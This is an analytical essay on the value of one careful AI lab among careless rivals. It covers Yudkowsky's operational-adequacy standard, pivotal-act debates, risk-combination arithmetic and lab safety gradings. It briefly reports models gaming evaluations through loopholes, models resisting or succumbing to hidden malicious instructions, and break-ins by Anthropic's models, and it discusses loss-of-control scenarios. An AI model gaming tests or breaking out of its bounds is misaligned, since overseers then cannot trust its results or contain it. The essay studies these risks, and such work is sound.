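# What one careful AI lab is worth when its rivals are careless

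## What an operationally adequate AI lab is, and why its value depends on its rivals

A few companies, known as labs, build the most capable AI systems. Many researchers, including some at these labs, think that much more powerful systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, if their builders fail at alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The labs differ a good deal in how seriously they take this danger. Officials, donors, board members and people considering job offers may therefore have to judge how much safer one careful lab makes the world when its competitors are careless.

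Suppose there are five labs at about the same level of capability. Four of them train and release models as fast as they can, with only the security and testing their customers insist on. The fifth guards its models against theft, tests them for dangerous abilities before release, and has a board that would give up a year of revenue rather than run a system nobody understood. Even if the fifth lab never has an accident, the other four might, and a bad enough accident at any of them would affect everyone, including the fifth lab's staff and customers. The fifth lab's value therefore depends on what it can do about the other four as well as on its own care.

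Real AI labs vary in a similar way. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, Anthropic earned the highest overall grade and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, though ranking first does not show that a lab is careful enough.

### The six demands

The most exacting description of a careful lab comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. He used to complain that "there is no good guy group in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human intellectual ability). When an AI researcher asked him what a good group would look like, he answered in November 2017 with the document that became *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. MIRI did not publish it until 30 May 2022. His colleague Rob Bensinger explained in the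 comments that staff had tried several times to rewrite the draft, never liked the result, and released it nearly unchanged. MIRI calls a project that meets the whole standard "operationally adequate".

Yudkowsky's first demand is trustworthy command, which concerns who controls the project's intellectual property, including any running AGI, in law and in practice. In an adequate project, everyone in the chain of command, including every member of the governing board, understands how hard and how dangerous alignment is. The board would not object if the technical leaders kept disk-erasure measures ready in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. Yudkowsky had in mind Larry Page of Google, who by his account expected AGI to be friendly automatically, and Elon Musk, who in late 2015 apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI.

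Research closure is the ability to keep discoveries inside the project. It is adequate when everybody on the project agrees with the policy and staff learn only what their own work requires. Operational security protects the same secrets from thieves. It is adequate when a major government would need more than a routine effort to steal the project's code unnoticed. Yudkowsky described the grade just below adequate as "Your little brother cannot steal the IP." Staff at an adequate project pass screening like that used for government security clearances, and its AGI runs in a server room with no outside connection and with cleared guards inside, never on a commercial cloud.

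Common good commitment means that an adequate lab's leaders are committed, for the distant future, to something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. Over the next few years, it means that they do not act on every idea that seems good to them, and that their first priority is not to destroy humanity themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that if Google or Facebook had consistently thought this way, they would have worried much earlier about what social media does to people's thinking.

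Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest of the six to obtain. An adequate project has a technical lead who has already shown the ability to invent new and deep safety measures, and who has enough standing in the organisation to get them implemented. The team writes down its safety assumptions and keeps checking that they are still true. The mindset is hard to obtain because people who lack it cannot easily recognise it in others, so a new project will lack it by default. Yudkowsky thought that in practice a project would have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares on this point, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a possible alternative. A reader may fairly be wary of this standard, because Yudkowsky set it and is himself one of the three people likely to meet it.

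The last requirement is resources. A project has adequate resources if it can get things done two years ahead of anyone else and it isn't obvious that competitors could catch up even if they tried. In the document's opening summary, the required lead is only a year or more. In Yudkowsky's view, DeepMind was the obvious candidate in 2017, though it fell short on other requirements.

Strength on one dimension does not make up for weakness on another. Merging projects does not help either, because a project with adequate secrecy that joins a less secretive one becomes a closed group inside an open organisation, which Yudkowsky rates as inadequate.

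### The plan behind the demands

Ordinary companies don't need measures to erase their disks as a defense against their own boards. The demands make sense only given the job Yudkowsky expected the project to do.

MIRI (2017) described that job in the strategic background to its year-end fundraiser, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. To get there, humanity would need a stable period in which to work out what it wants. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the years in which any new AGI project might destroy the world. This would take some powerful technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it in time was an AGI that safely carried out a small set of science and engineering tasks. The builder would be an operationally adequate project that had a technical edge over everyone else and understood in detail what its own system was computing.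 MIRI wanted this AGI to be minimal, with only the capabilities it needed, because every added capability makes alignment harder. MIRI said that no project at the time met all the conditions.

Yudkowsky included the same aim in his definition of alignment mindset, which says that an adequate organisation targets the least dangerous AI that can prevent the next AGI project from destroying the world. Using AI in this way is usually called a pivotal act. His usual example is a system that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. He said that this example slightly overestimates the power required and that he did not advocate it.

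The thresholds follow from this plan. Yudkowsky expected the project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet trust to perform the act, but that anyone could make world-destroying by removing the safeties and running it at full power. A leak of the code during that year would be fatal. A leak of the key ideas would be nearly as bad, since he guessed that a careless group could use them to build, with a tenth of the labour, an AGI that nobody could align. The project succeeds if the time T it needs to make its system safe enough for the act is shorter than its lead L over the next project. Yudkowsky put T at a year or more, which is presumably why he asked for a lead of two. The guards, the screening and the silos are meant to prevent a leak that would suddenly erase that lead.

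The demand for near-saintly leaders has a separate reason. After the act, the operators would have to keep preventing everyone else from doing anything dangerous with AGI. Any ambitious later use of the technology, including enhancing human intelligence, would need their consent. Yudkowsky thought the loss could be permanent if that group had bad values or a narrow view of who deserves rights.

On this plan, the careful lab among the five is worth almost everything, because MIRI's main route to a good outcome depends on it. The four careless labs matter because they limit how much time the careful lab has, and only the fastest of them sets that limit. The other three could become twice as reckless without changing anything, as long as they stayed behind and stole nothing, but the careful lab would gain some time if all four reformed.

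### What changes without a pivotal act

By September 2021 Yudkowsky himself no longer thought the plan would work. He said that nothing a handful of coordinated projects could do would prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months or two years later. He said the same of a handful of major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. His reason was that an AI strong enough to stop the next group would be too hard to align in the time available. People at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he could imagine Anthropic declining to turn its system up to a lethal level. But he expected the technology to reach Facebook's researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another a couple of years later. On this view a careful lab can do little more than delay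 the end of the world, though he still preferred a delay of a year to none, since a year leaves room for a surprise.

Other critics reject the plan even where it might be feasible. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, disputes the usual argument for it. The argument's premises are that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first safe project lets the others continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe system. It concludes that the first project should use its AGI to shut the rest down by force, through sabotage, threats or mass propaganda. Critch accepts the first premise, and would accept the second if it said "the world" instead of "the first safe project". He denies that the conclusion follows, because the lab can get help from others. It can show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those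 outsiders can help to regulate AI. He also argues that merely intending a pivotal act does harm years in advance, because rivals who learn of the plan fear for their property and safety, conclude that the winner will take everything, and hurry. He adds that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy.

Christiano, whom Yudkowsky had named as one of the few people fit to lead a good project, replied with a similar argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argued that a lab strong enough to restrict everyone's computers would be strong enough to dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks no single act has to be decisive. Aligned AI can lower the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the danger convincingly, and by using up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities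 that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. Critch made a related proposal in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where many people and institutions together bring about the change of course.

The central question is how far anyone can persuade governments. A commenter under Critch's first essay objected that most people who favour pivotal acts have given up on convincing global institutions, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Christiano concedes that strict limits on computing would be an unusual success by historical standards. He still thinks them much likelier than Yudkowsky's own estimate of humanity's chances of survival, so someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky has little reason to prefer the pivotal act to ordinary politics. That seems right, but it only compares two approaches that are both unlikely to succeed.

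Both objections have the same implication for the value of a careful lab. In the five-lab example, the careful lab safely builds a system as powerful as any. Nobody stops the other four, and within months or a couple of years they have systems just as powerful. The careful lab has removed the risk it would have created, and how much that lowers the total depends on how the labs' risks combine. But its lead no longer solves the rest of the problem, because there is no single act it could use the lead to carry out. The deadline recurs with each more capable generation of systems.

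Anything else the lab achieves must come from changing what the other four do, or what happens after one of them fails. It might find alignment methods that the others adopt, or set an example that they copy. Its evidence might persuade a legislature to bind all five. Its AI might also help defend everyone, for instance by finding and patching security holes before a rival's runaway system can use them. All of these depend on people the careful lab does not control. A rival can ignore a method that slows it down, a law may not apply to labs abroad, and defence may lose to attack.

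Yudkowsky's demand for operational security is still almost fully justified after the change, because a thief who steals the careful lab's model gets its full power without the lab's caution. Most of his demand for alignment mindset also still applies, since the lab must avoid causing the catastrophe itself, and research by people who misjudge the problem will not help the other four labs. His instruction to build the minimal AI for a pivotal act no longer applies.

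The two-year lead loses its original purpose, but the lab still has to stay near the frontier, or it will study the wrong systems and its defences will be too weak. Closure now applies only to whatever makes models more capable, because a lab that hopes to help through research has to publish its safety methods. The demands on command and on the common good came largely from the prospect of one group holding a veto over the future. Without that prospect, the lab doesn't need a board committed to coherent extrapolated volition, but it still needs someone able and willing to stop a profitable project.

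### Frameworks and races

The safety policies that labs now publish are much more modest than the 2017 list. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer promises to put particular safeguards in place before going further if tests show that a model can do a certain kind of harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, and the frameworks describe measures that developers intend to take. A framework doesn't require a two-year lead or a pivotal act, so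 it suits a lab that expects its rivals to stay in business. It covers only that lab's own models, and the lab can revise it.

Competition can weaken such promises. In a race to the bottom, each developer cuts precautions because it expects the others to. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft about rivalry between states, traces the pattern to competition combined with externalities, meaning harms to people other than the one taking the risk. A new capability may be most dangerous just after it arrives, before users have learned what errors it makes, and intense rivalry gives states a reason to deploy it then. The same logic applies to the five labs. A lab that spends an extra month on testing loses a month of sales, while everyone shares the benefit if the testing prevents an accident.

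In a race to the top, by contrast, one lab's safer practice pushes its rivals to match it, perhaps because customers, recruits or regulators come to expect it. How far this can go depends partly on why the rivals are hurrying. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, rejects the common description of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview, that too many of the players want to race. A lab that hurries only out of fear of its rivals may slow down once one of them shows that it can be careful without falling behind, but a lab that wants to race will copy the careful one only where it would otherwise lose customers, lose staff or face legal penalties.

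## Choosing the comparison and the rule by which risks combine

In the five-lab example, the careful lab runs less risk itself and may also make the other four safer. Which of these effects matters more depends on what the world would look like without the careful lab and on how the risks at several labs combine into one risk for everybody. It is easy to make assumptions about both without noticing.

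### The world without the careful lab

Suppose the careful lab had never opened. Its engineers would still want to work on frontier AI, its investors would still have money, and its customers would still want a capable model. They might all turn to another new company that builds equally powerful systems with no more care than the rest, making five careless labs. Or the money and the people might go into something else, leaving only the four careless labs.

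The choice between these comparison worlds can determine whether the careful lab's value is positive or negative. If a careless lab would have taken its place, the careful lab deserves credit for the whole difference between its own risk and the replacement's. If no lab would have, the careful lab adds risk, and even a small amount counts against it unless it does some good elsewhere. Defenders of the lab can always assume a replacement and critics can always assume none, but neither group has observed the world it describes. The chance of a replacement depends on how scarce talent, chips and investors are, and on whether the founders drew in money that would otherwise have stayed out of AI.

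People who set out to found a careful lab may end up with a careless one. Yudkowsky warned in 2017 that failed attempts to create a single leading good project could produce even worse competitors.

The right comparison also depends on the decision. A board member considering whether to close the lab should ask where its staff and chips would go. Someone with a job offer should compare the lab with them on staff to the lab with the next-best applicant, because their choice doesn't determine whether the lab exists. Joining a very valuable lab can still be a poor choice if the next applicant is just as good.

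### Four rules for combining risks

Under the any-failure rule, a catastrophe happens if any one lab fails. This rule fits accidents and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its makers and does damage that nobody else can contain. Each lab is a separate source of risk, so even the careful one adds to the total.

Two other rules come from economics. A public good is something, such as a flood defence, that protects people whether or not they paid for it. The standard theory took the amount of a public good to be the sum of what everyone contributed. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out what happens under two alternatives. The smallest contribution sets the level of a weakest-link good, and the largest sets the level of a best-shot good. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied both rules to computer systems that many people maintain,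 using the defence of a city as an illustration. A wall of uneven height protects the city only as well as its lowest point does, but if the city has several walls, the highest one determines how well it is protected.

The weakest-link rule suits deliberate misuse. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that someone who wants help with biological terrorism can choose the model with the fewest safeguards. Making a safe company even safer may then make little difference. But the least guarded model also has to be capable enough to help. While the careful lab is ahead, its model may be the only one that is, in which case its refusals protect people until a careless lab catches up.

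This rule is easy to confuse with the any-failure rule because both suggest a chain. This rule applies when an attacker looks for the weakest lab, so strengthening any other lab doesn't reduce the risk. The any-failure rule applies to accidents, which can happen at any lab, including the best one, so making a strong lab stronger still removes some risk.

The best-shot rule suits defence, such as patching security holes, because everyone is protected once the best defender shares its fixes. How much that protection is worth depends on the cost of attacking. In Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, each side weighs the cost of its effort against what it stands to gain. If the defender gains more relative to its cost, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter attacks. If the attacker gains more relative to its cost, the attacks continue even though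 the defender has to make its greatest effort.

Under the winner-only rule, only the safety of the lab that first reaches decisive capability matters. MIRI's 2017 plan relied on this rule. Wiblin described a current version, in which one company's AI starts improving itself so quickly that nobody else can react in time. He worried that the most reckless company might be in front because it spends the least on safety. Karnofsky replied that the runaway progress could also start at a more careful company, and that a reckless latecomer would then be behind and short of resources.

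The dangers from AI do not all follow the same rule. Varian likewise observes that the reliability of many systems depends on a mix of rules. Judging a real lab therefore requires considering which danger is largest as well as how careful the lab is.

### A worked example

Suppose each of the four rivals has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some fixed period, and the careful lab has a 2% chance. These figures are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and nobody has measured the real ones. For now, we also assume that the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one lab does not change the chance of a failure at another.

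Under the any-failure rule, the world gets through only if every lab does. If p_i is the risk at lab i, the total risk is

R = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i),

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the labs together. With the careful lab present, R = 1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.98, or 35.7%. If a fifth careless lab takes its place, R = 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41.0%. The careful lab's own care is worth 5.2 percentage points.

That gain is the difference between the replacement's risk and the careful lab's, which is 8 points, multiplied by the chance that none of the four rivals fails, which is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The multiplication is needed because one lab's care makes a difference only if none of the others fails. If each rival's risk rises to 50% and the replacement's stays at 10%, the chance that none of the rivals fails drops to about 6%, and the same 8-point difference produces a gain of only 0.5 points. This is a problem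 for anyone who defends a careful lab on the ground that its rivals are terrible, because its care achieves less as their risk rises.

Without the careful lab or a replacement, the four careless labs would produce a total risk of 34.4%, so the careful lab adds 1.3 points. Since nobody knows whether a careless lab would have taken its place, the useful figure is the break-even probability of replacement, at which the careful lab leaves the expected total unchanged. This equals the careful lab's risk divided by the replacement's, here 2% divided by 10%, or 20%. If the probability of replacement is higher than that, the careful lab lowers the expected total even if it never influences anyone. If the careful lab's risk is really 5%, the break-even probability rises to 50%.

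Under the weakest-link rule, the total risk is 10% with or without the careful lab, so its care does not reduce the risk. Its presence helps only if it takes the place of a lab that would have been riskier than every existing rival. If that lab would have run a 15% risk, keeping it out lowers the total by 5 percentage points. Varian similarly finds that when the cost of taking care varies between parties, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, because a larger group is more likely to include a very careless member.

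Under the winner-only rule, if all five labs are equally likely to win, the total risk is the average of their individual risks. That is 8.4% with the careful lab and 10% with a careless replacement, a gain of 1.6 points. Comparing with an empty chair gives the same gain, because a careful lab that joins the race reduces the careless labs' chance of winning. The gain is proportional to the careful lab's chance of winning, so it would be 4 points if that chance were 50% and 0.4 points if it were 5%.

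Under the best-shot rule, the careful lab's value is its lead over the second-best defender. If its tools stop 80% of attacks and the best rival's tools stop 70%, the careful lab adds 10 percentage points of protection for everyone. If a careless rival has better tools, the careful lab adds nothing.

| Rule | Danger it fits best | Gain over a careless replacement | Gain over no fifth lab |
|---|---|---|---|
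| Any-failure | Accidents and loss of control | 5.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Weakest-link | Misuse by people who can choose their model | 0 | 0 |
| Winner-only | One lab gaining a decisive lead | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Best-shot | Attacks that a shared defence can stop | Its lead over the second-best defender | Its lead over the second-best defender |

### What influence on the rivals is worth

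So far the rivals' risks have stayed at 10%. Suppose the careful lab persuades each rival to take slightly more care, and each rival's risk falls to 9%. Under the any-failure rule, the total risk drops from 35.7% to 32.8%, a further 2.9 points. Reducing the careful lab's own risk to zero instead would have lowered the total by only 1.3 points.

Small changes at the rivals matter so much because there are four rivals and each has far more risk to cut. A one-point cut at the careful lab lowers the total by about 0.7 points. A one-point cut at every rival lowers it by more than four times as much, and the careful lab has only two points left to cut. The contrast is sharper in the more dangerous world, where each rival runs a 50% risk. Bringing every rival down to 49% then lowers the total by 0.5 points, as much as the careful lab does by keeping its own risk 8 points lower.

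The same arithmetic works against the lab if its influence is bad. Its models might push the others to hurry, or its success might attract more money into the race. If its presence raises each rival's risk from 10% to about 11.9%, the whole gain over a careless replacement disappears, even though the careful lab's own risk is eight points lower than the replacement's. Compared with a world with no fifth lab, the careful lab has to lower each rival's risk to about 9.5% just to offset the risk it adds.

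Nobody can measure the risk, so nobody could detect a change of half a point in it. The net value of a careful lab may therefore depend on effects too small to observe directly, and anyone judging that value has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether rivals adopt the lab's practices and whether they speed up when it releases a model.

Influencing rivals has different effects under the other rules. With a winner-only danger, cutting every rival's risk to 9% lowers the total by a further 0.8 points, and the gain over a careless replacement disappears once each rival reaches 12%. With a weakest-link danger, the lab has to persuade every rival. The total falls by a point if all four go down to 9%, but it doesn't change if three reform completely and one refuses. Anthropic similarly argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.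 With accidents, persuading one rival still helps. If that rival goes from 10% to 9%, the total falls by 0.7 points, even if the other three ignore the careful lab.

### How rivals choose their level of risk

A rival's 10% risk reflects its choices about testing, security and speed, and a careful competitor changes the incentives behind those choices. Economic models give some idea of how a rival might respond, though they describe simplified players who know what they stand to gain and lose.

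*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to AGI. Take the case where the leader wins everything. It pays a cost I to deploy its system. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V, and otherwise it suffers a ruinous loss D. A leader that cares only about itself goes ahead when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

The same ruin would also hit the follower, which had no say in the decision. A planner who cared about both developers would count the loss twice and wait until

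V > (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π.

With invented values of 1 for the cost, 50 for the loss and 90% for the chance of safety, the leader deploys for any prize above 6.7, while the planner would deploy only for a prize above 12.2. So a developer that fully accounts for its own destruction still deploys too early. The paper concludes that voluntary compliance with safety measures will not close this gap. Its planner counts only the two developers, and the gap would be much wider if the planner also counted everyone outside the industry.

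A rival can therefore be dangerous without being ignorant or unusually reckless. If the careful lab convinces a rival that the danger is real, the rival will become more careful, but only to the point that suits its own interests.

A careful lab can also give its rivals a reason to do less. In Varian's model, when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others do none. The same happens with best-shot goods. If safety research worked this way, each useful method the careful lab published would let the others cut their own research by the same amount, and the world would be no safer. Real companies are unlikely to cut back so exactly, but Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people relied on the efforts of others most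 under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, as predicted. Experimental subjects are very different from AI companies, but the finding is a reason to watch for rivals that cut their own defences because the careful lab's are good. Such cuts are one way a rival's risk could rise from 10% towards 11.9%.

Weakest-link goods are more encouraging, up to a point. Nobody gains by taking more care than the least careful party, so everyone can get stuck at a low level of care that none of them likes. Varian shows that this changes if one party moves first and the others can see what it has done. Each then matches the first mover up to the level it would want for its own sake, and the group ends up at the highest level that its least concerned member will accept. This is a fair theoretical case for a race to the top, though leading by example cannot raise the group's care beyond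 that level.

Varian then considers a legal rule in which a court sets a standard of due care, and anyone who falls below it pays for the others' losses if the system fails. This rule makes the efficient level of care a stable outcome, because a party that meets the standard has no reason to drop below it. After the worst AI accidents, there might be no court and no company able to pay, so a penalty would have to apply before the harm occurred.

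### When labs fail together

The assumption that the labs' failures are independent was convenient but probably wrong. AI labs use similar methods and read the same research, so several of them could make the same mistake about how to train a safe system. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, treats this as part of the wider problem that systems that are safe individually may not be safe together. Systems built partly from the same components can share weaknesses. The review found only six papers that engaged with the problem across the two fields, fewer than for any other theme it counted, so there is little evidence for estimating how closely the labs' failures are linked.

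Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that all the careless labs share a hidden flaw that would make them fail, that separate risks bring each one's total chance of failure to 10%, and that the careful lab does not have the flaw. Under the any-failure rule, the total risk is now 25.0% with the careful lab and 27.5% with a careless replacement, so its care is worth 2.5 percentage points, down from 5.2. Its care is worth less because, if the flaw exists, the other four labs will fail anyway, and a fifth failure would not add to the total risk.

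In an extreme case, each careless lab's entire 10% risk comes from the same flaw, so five careless labs are no more dangerous than one, and the total risk is 10%. Replacing one of them with a careful lab whose 2% risk has an unrelated cause raises the total to 11.8%, because the careful lab adds a new way for things to go wrong. This example is not a good basis for choosing a lab, but it shows that the common practice of adding up the labs' risks overstates what one lab's care achieves if they all make the same mistakes.

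But shared flaws also make the careful lab's research more valuable. If it finds the flaw and the others adopt its remedy, one discovery protects four labs. In the example with the 5% flaw, this lowers the total from 25.0% to 21.1%. The lab has to find the flaw first, though, and it may have the flaw too, in which case its 2% was an underestimate.

Correlation matters even more for Karnofsky's main reply to Wiblin. He concedes that if Anthropic keeps its safety measures to itself, the worst frontier AI may well decide the outcome. He hopes Anthropic can make such measures cheap and get others to adopt them. If most of the world's AI then behaves well, he doubts that the reckless minority would win. He says police work under far more constraints than criminals, but the rule of law mostly holds because the police and their allies have more resources. He expects the side with 90% or even 70%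 of the resources to win more often than not. He grants that biological weapons could in theory be an exception, and that the argument weakens if the reckless companies are ahead.

This amounts to rejecting the any-failure rule, because one lab's failure is no longer enough for a catastrophe. A rough model is that catastrophe follows only if at least three of the five labs fail. With independent failures, the total then falls from 35.7% to about 0.5%, or 0.9% if a careless lab replaces the careful one. The careful lab accounts for little of that drop. Restoring the shared 5% flaw raises the total to about 5.1%, nearly all of it from the flaw, which disables four of the defenders together. The careful lab's care then lowers the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

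So Karnofsky's optimism depends heavily on the well-behaved systems not all failing at once. One careful lab is also not enough, because a single lab among five equals holds only a fifth of the resources. The rest of the majority he needs has to come from rivals that adopted its measures or whose systems turned out well anyway.

### Whether partial improvement counts

The examples have also assumed that a lab can reduce its risk a little by taking a little more care. Yudkowsky doubts this. He tends to divide projects sharply into adequate and inadequate ones, and he pictures their prospects as a "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. A project at the bottom can improve a great deal and still have almost no chance of success. In 2017 he guessed that DeepMind might begin to rise from the bottom if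 it made four changes together: sealing off its most sensitive work, reaching adequate security, acquiring an alignment mindset inside the sealed group and giving that group trustworthy command.

One way to get such a curve is to make success depend on meeting many conditions at once, so that improving the odds on one helps much only when the others are already likely to be met. If success needs all six of Yudkowsky's conditions, and a project has a 30% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all six is about 0.07%. Doubling its chance on one condition raises that to only 0.15%. A project with a 90% chance on each condition starts at 53%, and making one of them certain adds almost 6 percentage points.

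Karnofsky rejects this picture. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay he published in 2026 in his own name, he writes that he aims to reduce risk at the margin. He does not think disaster is almost certain unless labs do dramatically better than any of them is on course to do. He told 80,000 Hours that he has tried hard to understand the opposing view and failed. His best guess is that its proponents treat every advanced AI as a ruthless optimiser that is harmless if its goal is exactly right and otherwise fatal.

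He thinks many AIs could be misaligned without wanting power. An AI might care about the wrong things, as people often do, and still do useful work under ordinary supervision. If AIs of roughly human ability behave this way for even a few months, labs could use them to do more alignment research than anyone has ever done and prepare for the more capable systems that follow. On this view, modest measures such as better monitoring can matter a great deal, because they only need to keep imperfect systems useful for a while.

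The disagreement therefore depends on what motives AIs turn out to have, and the evidence is weak on both sides. Karnofsky said in July 2025 that researchers had looked for AIs trying to gain resources and found few signs of them, but he also expected training to change in ways that might produce such drives. His observation is more than a year old and concerned much weaker models than today's. He also works at Anthropic, whose strategy makes most sense if partial improvements help. Yudkowsky's view rests largely on arguments he made about systems that did not exist at the time.

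The two views give very different results. Assigning every inadequate lab a 95% risk represents Yudkowsky's view. Under the any-failure rule, the chance that four such rivals all avoid failure is less than one in 100,000, so even a perfect fifth lab lowers the total risk by almost nothing. Reducing every rival's risk to 90% also achieves almost nothing. The careful lab can make a large difference only if one lab wins decisively. With a one-in-five chance of winning, a fully adequate lab with a 2% risk lowers the total by 18.6 percentage points, while a lab that has only improved from 95% to 90% lowers it by 1 point. On this view, a lab deserves little credit for being safer than its rivals if it is still inadequate.

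If Karnofsky is right, the earlier figures apply. Each safety measure that a rival adopts lowers the total risk, and four rivals that each cut their own risk by one point lower it more than any further cut the careful lab can make to its own. A lab that takes this view should care a lot about what its safety measures cost, since rivals are more likely to copy cheap ones.

Uncertainty brings the two positions closer than they look. Suppose a sharp threshold exists somewhere on a scale of care from 0 to 100, but nobody knows where. If every position is equally likely, each step up the scale adds one percentage point to the chance of having passed it. Anyone who calls partial improvement worthless must therefore be confident that the threshold lies far above anything the labs will reach. Yudkowsky is confident of this, while Karnofsky is not. An official who thinks each is equally likely to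 be right should cut the incremental gains roughly in half. A careful lab that also lowers each rival's risk to 9% would then be worth about 4 points more than a careless replacement, down from about 8 in the full calculation.

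## Checking whether a lab is careful enough to count

The worked example gave the careful lab a 2% risk and each rival 10%. Nobody can measure such a figure directly at a real company. When an outsider calls a lab careful, the lab may be adequate, which on Yudkowsky's standard means that it meets all six demands. It may be safer than its rivals but still fall far short of that standard. Or it may only seem safer, because it publishes more or because its staff talk more about the danger. If a lab believed to carry a 2% risk actually carries a 9% risk, the break-even probability that a careless lab would otherwise have taken its place rises from 20% to 90%.

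Most of the evidence about the labs comes from the labs themselves. Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but only what a company agrees to show them. The panels that grade companies work mainly from published documents.

### What the grades measure

The broadest recent grading is the summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped the indicators into six domains, and gave the evidence to seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance. Each expert graded the domains they knew best against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before that summer's break-ins came to light.

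| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall (out of 4.3) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Every other company scored D+ or lower. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance, disclosure, its safety framework and its record on current harms. The two companies have the same letter grades in risk assessment and existential safety, the domains most relevant to catastrophe. FLI puts OpenAI slightly ahead in risk assessment because OpenAI tests for more kinds of danger and uses a wider range of outside testers. One panel member called Anthropic's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

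A company that writes a lot can score higher than it deserves on an index like this. FLI had to assume that official reports were truthful, and it concedes that it cannot assess how well the companies protect their models from theft. Some indicators also have little to do with accidents. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered FLI's own questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

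The labs rank differently when the models themselves are tested. Labs usually report their own tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, but in December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that gathers independent results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker measured how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is not Google's flagship. Google's Gemini 4 models were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, with Anthropic's close behind.

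### Who can stop the company

An outsider can check for trustworthy command by looking for a person or body that can halt a profitable model over the chief executive's objection. FLI's panel did not find one at OpenAI, where the leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. The panel could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the company's directors.

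It is harder to tell whether such a body would ever use its power. The Trust may request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August 2026 report and thought it should at least do so next time. Critics also doubt that the Trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive, since the investor agreement that might settle the matter is not public. Anthropic's stock market listing, which Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* in November 2026, gives the company many more owners with a reason to object to a costly delay.

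Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, put the broader case against Anthropic in a list of nine complaints. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reported both sides. Several of the complaints concern whether anything binds the company:

- The 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gave up the unilateral commitment to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot provide enough assurance about risk.
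- A second and weaker "frontier compliance framework" places no binding limits on models that Anthropic uses only internally.
- In a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, the company blamed break-ins by its models on a misconfiguration and not on misaligned goals.

Amodei answered by listing decisions that had hurt the company, including support for California's AI safety law SB 53, very aggressive filtering of biology requests, the delay of its Mythos model, a clash with the US Department of War, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions hurt it substantially and does not think any were "nefarious schemes".

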